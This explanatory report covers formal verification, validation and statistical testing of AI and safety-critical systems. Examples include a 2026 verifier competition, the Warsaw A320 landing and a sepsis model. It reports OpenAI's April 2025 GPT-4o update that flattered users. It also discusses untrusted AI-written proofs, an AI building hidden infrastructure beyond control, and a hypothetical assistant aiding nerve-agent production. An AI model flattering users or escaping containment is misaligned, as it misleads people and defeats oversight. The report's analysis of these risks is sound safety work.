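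Results counted as "proved" may also be wrong, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the cases in advance. A tool that claims a violation has to supply the input that causes it, which the organisers can run, but a tool that claims a proof gets its points unless somebody else finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT took first place on the vision transformer benchmark by claiming proofs in all 200 cases, 77 more than the overall winner. ACT came tenth overall, and the organisers penalised it for ten answers on other benchmarks. It may have found a better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The benchmark is unlikely to show which, because its proposers had removed nearly all the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

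On other benchmarks, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They also changed the rules on rounding. In earlier years, a small tolerance meant that two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both be counted as correct. A counterexample must now break the specification exactly, on one fixed version of the software, before it can refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases will still depend on that software. A longer-term aim is for tools to output proofs that others can check.

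### Why researchers prove local robustness

At least eleven of the 24 benchmarks, as their proposers describe them, test some form of local robustness, meaning that small changes to a chosen input do not change its label. Katz and colleagues measure a change by its largest effect on any single number in the input, so every pixel of a photograph may change, but none by more than the limit. They used Reluplex to test one of the ACAS Xu networks at five points. At the first point, it found a change of advice within a distance of 0.05 but proved that there was none within 0.025. At another, it proved that the advice stays the same within 0.1. A claim that a network is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the points and the distance.

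Local robustness is popular partly because it avoids a hard problem of specification. Nobody can write a formula for which pixel arrangements show a cat, but once a person has labelled one photograph, "the same label" is a precise requirement for all images close to it. The small region also makes the computation easier, because most neurons stay either active or inactive throughout it. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove a global version, which covers all inputs. This requires reasoning about two copies of the network side by side, and they succeeded only on small networks.

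Local robustness means that a model's answer does not change suddenly near a chosen input. It provides very little evidence about whether the model behaves harmfully, because a stable answer can still be wrong or harmful. A classifier that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust. So is a chat assistant that explains how to make a nerve agent, provided it also does so for every slight variation of the question.

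Even for image classifiers, tools can certify only some of the test images. One of the competition's benchmarks uses six networks trained specifically to be easier to certify. The most accurate one for small colour photographs labels 85 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 60 per cent when each pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 steps. The two networks trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled about 57 per cent correctly, and about 35 per cent were certified against changes of that size.

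The sentence filter in the table is the closest thing in the competition to the safety filter on the imaginary chat assistant. It is meant to guarantee that a chatbot recognises when someone asks whether it is human, or asks a medical question that it could answer dangerously. The specification starts from sentences of the kind the filter should catch, along with variations that contain typing errors, use different words or, with the help of a language model, rephrase the sentence completely. An existing model turns each variation into a list of 30 numbers. For each original sentence, the filter must correctly classify every point in the smallest box in that 30-dimensional space that contains all the sentence's variations.

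The filter satisfied the property in 418 of the 1,080 boxes and violated it in the other 662. Each proof covers only what happens after the encoder turns a sentence into numbers, and nobody verified the encoder. A new paraphrase, or perhaps the same question in Hungarian, could fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The violations are also hard to interpret, because a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

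### Two obstacles for language models

Scale is the first obstacle to verifying language models. The designers of the competition's vision transformers deliberately made them narrow and only two or three layers deep, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. Even so, the best undisputed result covered only 123 of 200 cases, for pixel changes of one step in 255. A modern language model has billions of parameters and runs once for every word or part of a word it writes, so a claim about a whole reply would have to cover a long chain of runs, each depending on the last.

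Faster verifiers would reduce this obstacle but not the second, which is that nobody has a formal statement of "harmful" or "aligned". For the assistant, the property to prove would be something like "for every conversation, the replies give no material help with chemical weapons". A verifier needs that property as a condition on the model's inputs and outputs, but whether a text gives material help also depends on what the reader already knows and does next. Using a filter's verdict as the specification would leave open whether the filter catches every dangerous reply.

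NIST wrote in its 2025 outline that "formal verification of large models is not generally achievable". It added that some characteristics of systems based on large language models probably cannot be established with complete certainty. The 2026 competition gives no reason to disagree, since its largest network classifies images. The word "generally" leaves room for proofs of narrow properties. NIST's statement also applies only to the model, not to the software around it. An engineer could prove today that the assistant's server never sends a flagged reply, regardless of the model's size.

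### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that AI developers should nevertheless aim for proofs about what powerful systems do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give this programme its name and a definition. Their seventeen-strong group includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex. A guaranteed safe system needs three things:

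- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which says mathematically which of those effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate, open to audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In Zave and Jackson's formula, the world model serves as W and the safety specification as the requirement R. The proposal would therefore make the whole argument mathematical, including the step that was missing for ACAS Xu, from the system's advice to whether aircraft collide. The certificate holds only relative to the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues want that model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

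The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs, a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, because it relies on the inputs in use resembling those tested, and an adversary will look for inputs that don't. They compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

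Andrew Dickson (2024) gives the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He replies that engineers' models of real structures produce estimates, and that nobody has proved how any engineered system will behave in the physical world. The Perseverance rover's engineers formally verified properties of its onboard software, but not its landing on Mars. One analysis Dickson cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software.

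His next two objections concern the world model. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of one specially simplified cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need the body's starting state, and a multi-year project at Google had recently mapped only about a millionth of one human brain. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same complaint about biology and compares the demand to a thousand years of progress.

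Dickson also doubts that a user could make much use of such a proof. Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser has to establish that their machine matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. A user of an online chatbot has no way to check this.

Some of this criticism targets a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Dickson takes advocates to be promising failure rates of zero, but the definition allows limits on the probability of failure. A reader commenting on Dickson's essay also points out that proponents have proposed narrower goals, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that doesn't require simulating a human body, but someone has to decide which pathogens go on the list, and a synthesiser that made a new virus not on the list would still satisfy the specification. The narrower goal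 makes the proof feasible by replacing the biology with an unproved assumption that the list is adequate.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in a comment. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that verification is possible. He added that the laws of physics that matter on Earth are known, that engineers have tested models built on them, and that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. Another commenter replied that knowing the fundamental laws doesn't provide usable models, and that nobody has predicted from those laws alone how water freezes under pressure.

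When a reader asked whether he could really prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. He wants software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and provable limits on the computing power available to an AI. This goal is more modest and much more plausible, because the specification describes how a lock or a chip behaves and doesn't have to define harm. But the specification also doesn't cover what the AI will do. One commenter objected that an AI could build its own hidden infrastructure. Omohundro called this "potentially huge" and said his eventual designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure.

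It is much easier to prove that a program is safe from the outside world than to prove that it won't cause harm there. As another reader of the exchange explained, a programmer can prove that her code never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. To prove that, she would need a specification that describes every way every other system might fail.

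### Proving the software that an AI writes

Much of the optimism about formal verification in AI concerns the programs an AI writes rather than the AI itself. The AI produces a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small trusted checker rejects the proof if it is wrong. Omohundro considers this pattern hugely important because it works even if nobody trusts the AI.

Suppose a language model writes the code that withholds an assistant's flagged replies, along with a proof that the code never sends one. Once the checker accepts the proof, the guarantee holds even if the model was careless or malicious, provided that a person has read the specification and the usual assumptions about the compiler and hardware are true. A model that also wrote the specification could make it so weak that any program would pass. The proof covers only this code, so the same model could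 still help someone poison another person.

Dickson accepts that AI will probably make proofs easier to find, but argues that the hard work comes earlier, in modelling the world and writing the specification, and that in 2024 there was much less evidence that AI could help with either. If he is right, easier proofs will greatly increase the amount of verified software but bring us little closer to proving how a language model behaves. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* takes a similar view. He likes the idea of using AI to build verified software, but denies that it can replace work on AI safety, partly because anyone who built only such tools would lose out to developers of general-purpose AI.

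One line of research tries to connect the two kinds of proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, a supporter describes training a network on a task such as adding numbers, then using an automated method to extract the algorithm it learned as Python code. The researchers translated the code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof is about the extracted program, so it is useful to someone who runs that program in place of the network. Applying it to the network would also require a proof that the two always give the same answer.

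Vibecheck, an AI-written tool with no proof of its own correctness, came second in the 2026 competition. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It solved 3,108 cases, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers penalised none of its answers. That is good evidence from testing, but it doesn't show that Vibecheck's code is correct, and the tool's 1,947 claimed proofs depend on that code. If verifiers had to output proofs that a small independent program could check, as the organisers eventually want, users could rely on those results without trusting Claude or the developers.

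## Validation: showing that the specification fits the need

Every proof described so far compared a system with an existing specification. A verifier checks only the system against the specification, so its verdict would be the same whether the specification suited the users or harmed them. Testing against a specification has the same limit, because the tester judges each output by that specification.

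*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives an example. A programmer wants to split a number C into two factors, so she specifies that the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. She writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and gives it the number 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14, and it would return 1 and C for any number, which the specification allows. She adds a requirement that neither factor be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

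She found both mistakes by running the program with an answer in mind. Smith grants that people often find such mistakes while attempting a proof, because they have to state their assumptions exactly. A failed proof can also lead people to recheck the specification, as with the ACAS Xu property that turned out to be wrong, but the failure shows only that the system and the specification don't match. Somebody who knows how the system behaves in use has to decide which one to correct.

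### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died. According to section 11.2, *Reliability requirements*, of the textbook *Software Engineering*, the braking software had worked as specified.

An A320 has wheel brakes, spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift) and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Reverse thrust is catastrophic in the air, so the designers made the reversers wait for evidence of a landing. The investigators give the exact conditions in the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw. For the reversers, the formula from the first section looks like this:

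- S: when the pilot selects reverse thrust, the reversers deploy if and only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed.
- W: both shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.
- R: when the pilot selects reverse thrust, the reversers deploy if and only if the aircraft is on the ground.

R follows from W and S, but in Warsaw W was false for nine seconds. The flight recorder shows what happened.

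| Time (UTC) | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main wheels touch the runway |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheel touches |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilot selects full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Recorder registers the left main wheels on the ground |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully raised |
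| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full available power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

Compressing one shock absorber takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes, so about a fifth of its weight, evenly shared, would have compressed both. But it was moving so fast that the wings still carried most of the load, and the pilot had banked to the right against a crosswind, which put the right wheels down first. The crew thought they had landed, and in the ordinary sense they had, since two of the three sets of wheels were on the runway. But the logic required weight on both main landing gear legs.

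The spoilers could also rise if the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The aircraft was moving at more than twice that speed, but a wheel picks up the aircraft's speed only if it grips the runway. The Main Commission thought the aircraft had probably been aquaplaning since the start of the rollout. Van Lamsweerde's suggestion that the designers relied on turning wheels therefore fits one of the two conditions for the spoilers, but not the reversers, which depended on the shock absorbers alone.

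W combines the claim that the shock absorbers are never both compressed in the air with the claim that they are always both compressed on the ground. The first claim held, so nothing deployed in flight, but the second failed. A looser rule, such as accepting one compressed shock absorber, would have started the braking earlier in Warsaw but might also let the reversers deploy on an aircraft that has bounced back into the air. The designers could not have learned how to weigh those dangers from any proof about the software.

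The nine-second delay used up 755 metres of runway. The investigators calculated an average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared for the rollout. At that rate, an aircraft slowing from 170 knots stops in about 1,820 metres, and 2,030 metres of runway remained when the right wheels touched down. This rough estimate is optimistic because lightly loaded wheels brake badly, but it suggests that the delay mattered.

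The Main Commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause and the aircraft's design only as an influence on their actions. The crew landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and about 20 knots faster than normal because other pilots had warned of windshear. The tower, using delayed data, had reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but the crew's own instruments showed the tailwind, and they could still have abandoned the landing.

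The tailwind limit is also an environment assumption. Van Lamsweerde calls this kind an "expectation", meaning that it prescribes how people should behave and the machine cannot enforce it. He contrasts it with a "domain hypothesis", such as the assumption that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°C. Expectations may need their own measures, such as written procedures. Lufthansa's procedures for windshear told pilots to add up to 20 knots, but the manual's landing-distance tables did not show the extra runway this would require.

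Engineers can also change S so that it relies less on W. The crew could not override the logic, and the investigators asked Airbus to analyse whether pilots could have an emergency override.

### Smith's argument

Smith opens with another example of a false assumption. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen, and the designers had not foreseen this.

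Smith, then at Xerox and Stanford, argues that a proof of correctness could not have prevented this. Before writing a program, people form a model of the part of the world it will deal with, which has to leave things out. A model of drug treatment may include the patient's weight but not his taste in music. The programmers then write the specification and the program in terms of that model, and a proof shows that the two are compatible. But the system acts on the world, including whatever the model left out. The proof does not cover the relation between the model and the world, and Smith writes that "we have no theory" of that relation.

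Smith therefore wants computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". Unlike Fetzer's argument, which came three years later, Smith's objection would hold even if every computer carried out its program perfectly, because the program could still be based on a bad model.

More careful specification is of limited help. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees, uses no more than 200 watts and costs less than $100 to make. A cold plastic bag might meet those terms, and so might a refrigerator that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. The terms can also be too strict. If a customer puts a working toaster inside and the temperature rises, we blame the customer, but the contract makes no exception for this. Human readers fill such gaps with common sense, and Smith thinks nobody could write all of it down.

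Simulation has the same weakness. A simulated missile attack contains only what its designers thought of, so if they forgot the moon when they built the warning system, they will probably forget it in the simulation too. Smith concludes that people should accept a program only after it has proved reliable in its real setting, with room for it to fail. He hoped that the missile defence system the United States was then planning would never undergo such a trial.

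Smith is right about what a proof establishes, but his contrast is too sharp in one respect. Engineers can put more of the world into the model, as Bak and Tran did when they added the movement of the aircraft to the ACAS Xu networks and found collisions. A better model can narrow the gap between model and world but never close it, and people can investigate what remains even without a general theory of the gap.

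The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes alongside Smith, goes further, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". The Warsaw accident only partly supports her claim, because the investigators attributed so much of it to the crew.

### Evidence about the need

Evidence for validation has to come from outside the specification. One source is hazard analysis, in which engineers start from a harm and work backwards to its possible causes. If they start from "the aircraft has landed and nothing slows it", they may well reach "only one shock absorber is compressed". For the imaginary chat assistant, they could reach Hungarian prompts or forty harmless-looking questions. Engineers can do this analysis before any accident happens, but they will find only the causes they can imagine.

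Expert reviewers extend that limit. A radar engineer who had bounced signals off the moon might have foreseen the false alarm at Thule. Trials with real users reveal facts that the users wouldn't think to mention, such as that residents of a care home share their door codes.

Field data come from the actual environment, so they can reveal a failure that nobody imagined, although sometimes only after it has hurt someone. They are also weak evidence about rare conditions. The Warsaw aircraft had completed 6,721 flights before the accident. Those flights support a claim about ordinary landings, but provide little evidence about a fast, banked landing on a flooded runway with a tailwind.

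### Whether validation is possible at all

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that no amount of such evidence validates a model of the natural world. They discuss computer models that governments used to decide, for example, whether a site could safely hold nuclear waste. They use "verification" to mean showing that a model is true, which they consider impossible. They also consider it impossible to show that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", which is how one American agency defined validation.

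Their argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as mathematics, the premises contain everything that matters. Natural systems are open. A model of groundwater, for example, needs figures for the rock at every point, but geologists can measure only some of them, and drilling enough holes to measure the rest would change the flow. Modellers fill the gaps with assumptions. If a prediction then fails, they may be unable to tell which assumption was wrong.

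A successful prediction is no easier to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel out. Oreskes and her co-authors also point to a fallacy. Suppose someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding her at home revising doesn't prove that it is raining, since she may have stayed in on a sunny day. In the same way, a true model would match the data, but a match doesn't prove that the model is true. They accept that matches "confirm" a model, in the sense of making it more probable, especially when there are many in varied conditions.

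This argument applies to W because W describes an open system. But the logic alone proves less about validation than the paper's opening claim of impossibility suggests. If validation requires certainty, no scientific claim can be validated, just as Oreskes and colleagues accept that none can be verified, and the word becomes useless. Even without certainty, the evidence that a system will meet the need can be strong or weak.

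Their practical evidence is more troubling. They cite a review of five groundwater models whose predictions were later checked against events, and none had predicted accurately. Sometimes the modellers had used a few years of data that did not cover the range of natural conditions, and sometimes the conditions changed. An AI developer who validates a model on last year's users faces both problems.

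Many modellers reply that a model needs only to be good enough for a stated purpose, not true, and that validation shows it is good enough. A street map that leaves out hills is valid for finding an address but not for planning a drain. Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists disagreed about validation. Some called it essential, some called it impossible, and others said that one can only invalidate a model.

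Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated the reply. They note that the hydrologist C. F. Tsang wanted modellers to validate a model for a specific process, site or range of use, but also let them relax the performance criterion when the data could not support it. They ask who then decides what is acceptable. Another group called a model adequate if it served to show compliance with federal regulations, which assumes the regulations are adequate.

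Despite these objections, tying validation to an intended use makes it achievable, provided that someone sets the use and the standard of success before seeing the results. Otherwise the modellers can narrow the intended use until the model fits it.

### A model with no single intended use

The developer of a general-purpose language model has trouble meeting that condition because people use the same model to draft contracts, practise Spanish and ask about chest pain. Each use has its own R and W, so evidence from one may be useless for another. If validity is relative to an intended use, the claim "this model has been validated" is incomplete without a stated use.

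One way to complete the validation is to validate each product built on the model. A hospital that wants the model to summarise discharge letters can say who will read the summaries, which errors would matter and what the doctors will check. The hospital, or the company selling to it, then validates the product, and may have to repeat this whenever the developer changes the model.

The developer can also choose a requirement that applies to every use, such as that the model gives nobody material help with chemical weapons. The developer then doesn't have to list the uses, but W must cover every user, including those trying to make W false. Meeting this requirement also doesn't show that the model summarises discharge letters well.

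Restricting the use in the terms of service takes less work. Van Lamsweerde would call "users shall not rely on this for medical advice" an expectation. If the developer knows that millions of people ask about their symptoms anyway, the expectation is false, and a validation that depends on it fails.

### The "validation set"

Machine-learning developers typically divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's internal numbers, and the "validation set" to compare versions and choose settings, such as how long to train. They set the test set aside until the end for a final measurement.

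The EU AI Act adopts this usage. It defines "validation data" as data for evaluating a trained system and for tuning its learning process and the settings it doesn't learn. One purpose is to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples. The Act reserves "testing data" for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. A developer can therefore use validation data as the Act defines it without asking whether the system meets anyone's need.

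A score on the validation set isn't even a fair measure of performance on similar data, because the developer has used that set to choose between versions of the system. Suppose that 100 versions of a classifier are all right 80 per cent of the time, and the developer scores each on 500 examples. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 84.5 per cent on average, though it is no better than the others.

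Some hydrologists similarly tuned a model on one part of their data, compared it with the rest, and called the comparison "verification". Oreskes and colleagues objected that the model usually fit the remaining data poorly and the modellers then adjusted it again, so the comparison became part of the tuning.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with both meanings. Its long-standing quality regulation for medical devices defined verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that a device fulfils specified requirements. It defined validation as confirming that the device can consistently fulfil the requirements for a specific intended use. Design validation meant showing that the device's specifications conform to users' needs and the intended uses, which is very close to this report's sense of validation. In February 2026 the FDA replaced much of that regulation with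 international standards, including the ISO 9000 vocabulary, which keep the distinction between verification and validation.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices warns that AI developers often use "validation" to mean curating data or tuning a model, and it reserves the word for its regulatory meaning. Otherwise, a manufacturer who wrote "we validated the model on 10,000 scans" might mean only that the scans helped to choose the settings.

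### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Medicine also has a third usage, "external validation", which means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than where its developers got their data. The best-known example in AI involves a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

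Wong and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Their main measure was the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than one without. Random scoring would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the study found 0.63.

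At the alarm threshold in the study, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Another of their results is more relevant to the clinical need. A doctor who has already given antibiotics gains little from an alert, so a useful model has to find patients the doctors have missed. The model they tested found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7 per cent of the sepsis cases. A model could score well at telling sepsis from other illnesses and still do badly on this measure if it mostly flagged patients the staff were already treating.

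The study covers one hospital system and an older version of the model. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The study's figures therefore don't measure how well later versions perform, but Epic's advice implies that a result from one hospital may not hold in another.

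### The GPT-4o update

Validation can fail within days when the need is harder to measure than sepsis. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon complained that the updated model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. AI researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

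OpenAI published an account of its mistakes in early May. Its offline tests, which score a model before real users see it, had generally looked good, and the small share of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It launched the update because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

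One of the changes was an extra training signal based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Using this signal relies on an environment assumption that users approve of the replies that are good for them. This is often true, but people also approve of flattery. The trial with real users could not expose the problem because it measured whether people liked the model, and so relied on the same assumption. The testers' unease, though not expressed as a score, was the best validation evidence that OpenAI had.

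### When people dispute the requirement

At Warsaw, everyone concerned wanted the aircraft to stop on the runway. Doctors disagree about how to define the start of sepsis, but they agree that it should be caught. There is no such agreement about a chat assistant's manner. Some users want encouragement and others want criticism, and the same person may want either at different times. OpenAI could recognise the April update as a failure because it was extreme. There are many degrees of agreeableness between that update and a model that contradicts everybody, and no fact about the software determines which is right.

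This makes alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend or value, unusually hard to validate. Smith illustrates the difficulty with a missile-warning system. The people want peace, the president thinks peace requires a strong defence, the defence department asks for nuclear weapons, and the order passes down until a technician writes a program to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. If a correct system is one that does what somebody intended, Smith asks, "whose intent matters?" He adds that the standard might instead be what we would say twenty years later that people should have intended.

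Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him plan a ten-day fast, and two reviewers read the conversation. They agree about what the assistant told him, how risky the fast is and how well he understood the risk. But one thinks an assistant should respect an adult's decision, and the other thinks it should refuse to help. They will disagree about whether the assistant met the requirement, and reading more transcripts won't settle it, because they already agree about the facts.

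Developers can validate a model against their own view of good behaviour by writing that view down as a requirement, publishing it and collecting evidence that the model meets it in use. To call the model aligned without saying whose view it is aligned with, they would also have to persuade everyone else to accept that view, which test results can't do.

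## Evaluation: what a run of passed tests supports

Even when everyone agrees on a requirement, passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972) that testing can show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence". The imaginary chat assistant's 2,000 unanswered prompts therefore don't prove that it will never answer a harmful one.

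When a system has too many inputs to test them all, Dijkstra was right that testing can't show that failures are absent. But testers may still be able to show that failures are rare, and use statistics to quantify how rare. For now, this section assumes that the 2,000 prompts measure the right thing and that the testers graded every reply correctly.

### A limit on the failure rate

Let p be the probability that the assistant answers a harmful prompt. If the prompts are independent, the probability that it answers none of n prompts is

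(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 1 per cent, the assistant would pass all 2,000 prompts about twice in a billion attempts, so the clean run practically rules out that rate. If p were 0.01 per cent, it would pass them all 82 per cent of the time, so the run is almost no evidence against that rate. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce such a good result less than 5 per cent of the time. For 2,000 prompts, that rules out failure rates above about 0.15 per cent.

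When every test has passed, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without that complication can claim a complication rate below 3 per cent.

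The assistant's clean run is compatible with a failure rate of 0.15 per cent, or 1,500 answers per million harmful requests of the kind tested. To support a claim of one in a million, the testers would need about three million prompts without a failure.

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be zero. Treating limits as estimates can make a system look worse than the evidence warrants. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this pessimism grows when people combine several limits. Suppose the testers send 2,000 prompts for each of ten kinds of harm and see no failures. The 95 per cent limit for each kind is 0.15 per cent, and adding the ten limits gives 1.5 per cent. But if the ten true rates added up to 1.5 per cent, a clean result on all 20,000 prompts would be almost impossible. The proper 95 per cent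 limit on their sum is still 0.15 per cent.

### The chance of another clean run

We calculate a 95 per cent limit by assuming a rate and working out how often the assistant would pass at that rate. The result is not a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below the limit, though people often read it that way. To calculate that probability from the pass, we also need a prior, which is a statement of how probable each rate seemed before the test.

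The uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely. After n passes, it gives the probability of passing the next m tests as

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The probability that the assistant refuses all of another 2,000 harmful requests is 2,001/4,001, or almost exactly one half. For the next million, it is 0.2 per cent. A tester who starts from this prior and sees a perfect score should therefore be nearly certain that the assistant will answer at least one of those million requests.

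The uniform prior is a strange choice for a model trained to refuse, since it implies that, before any testing, the assistant had an even chance of answering a harmful prompt. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 per cent, which raises the chance of a second clean run from 50 to 71 per cent. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failures have occurred. It recommends a prior that uses all the available information. This is good advice, but whoever chooses the prior must then defend the information used.

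### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the system just meets that target and its failure rate is constant, one copy running continuously would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

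Fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating the improvement would also take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first fix and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

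Bugs get harder to find as testing continues because the ones that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a command and control system. At its 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, that ratio had risen to 70.

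A chat assistant is easier to test than a flight computer in one respect, because its developer can send prompts to thousands of copies in parallel. Butler and Finelli allow for cases where testing can be sped up. A system that receives one input a day but can process a test input in a tenth of a second would need only about 16 months of testing for the same target. Sending three million prompts is therefore feasible, but somebody has to decide whether each reply is dangerous. At a minute per reply, that would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

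A program could do the grading instead. If it misses one dangerous reply in ten at random, the limit after three million clean results rises only from 1 to 1.1 in a million. But if it can't recognise the chemistry in Hungarian, it will miss those replies however many prompts are run. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) makes a similar point about software in general. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so a larger share of the remaining doubt was about whether the test equipment and the judgement of each output could be trusted.

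### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) measured tests in hours and found the same even odds as the uniform prior gives for the assistant. With no useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 without failing.

They then asked what an engineer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after those 1,000 hours, that the system had an even chance of lasting a million more. In one of their examples, she would have to start with a 45.8 per cent probability that it would last a million hours. The test would raise that figure by about four percentage points, so almost all her confidence would come from her prior belief.

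A good development process can justify some prior confidence, though less than its supporters often claim. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, the chance is 90 per cent, provided the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such a record with a long clean test would help, but not dramatically.

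This does not set a universal limit on what tests can support. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that even sympathetic authors had attributed such a limit to them, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They also said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident people can be in a claim, and they recommended looking for evidence of a "probability of perfection", the probability that a system has no faults.

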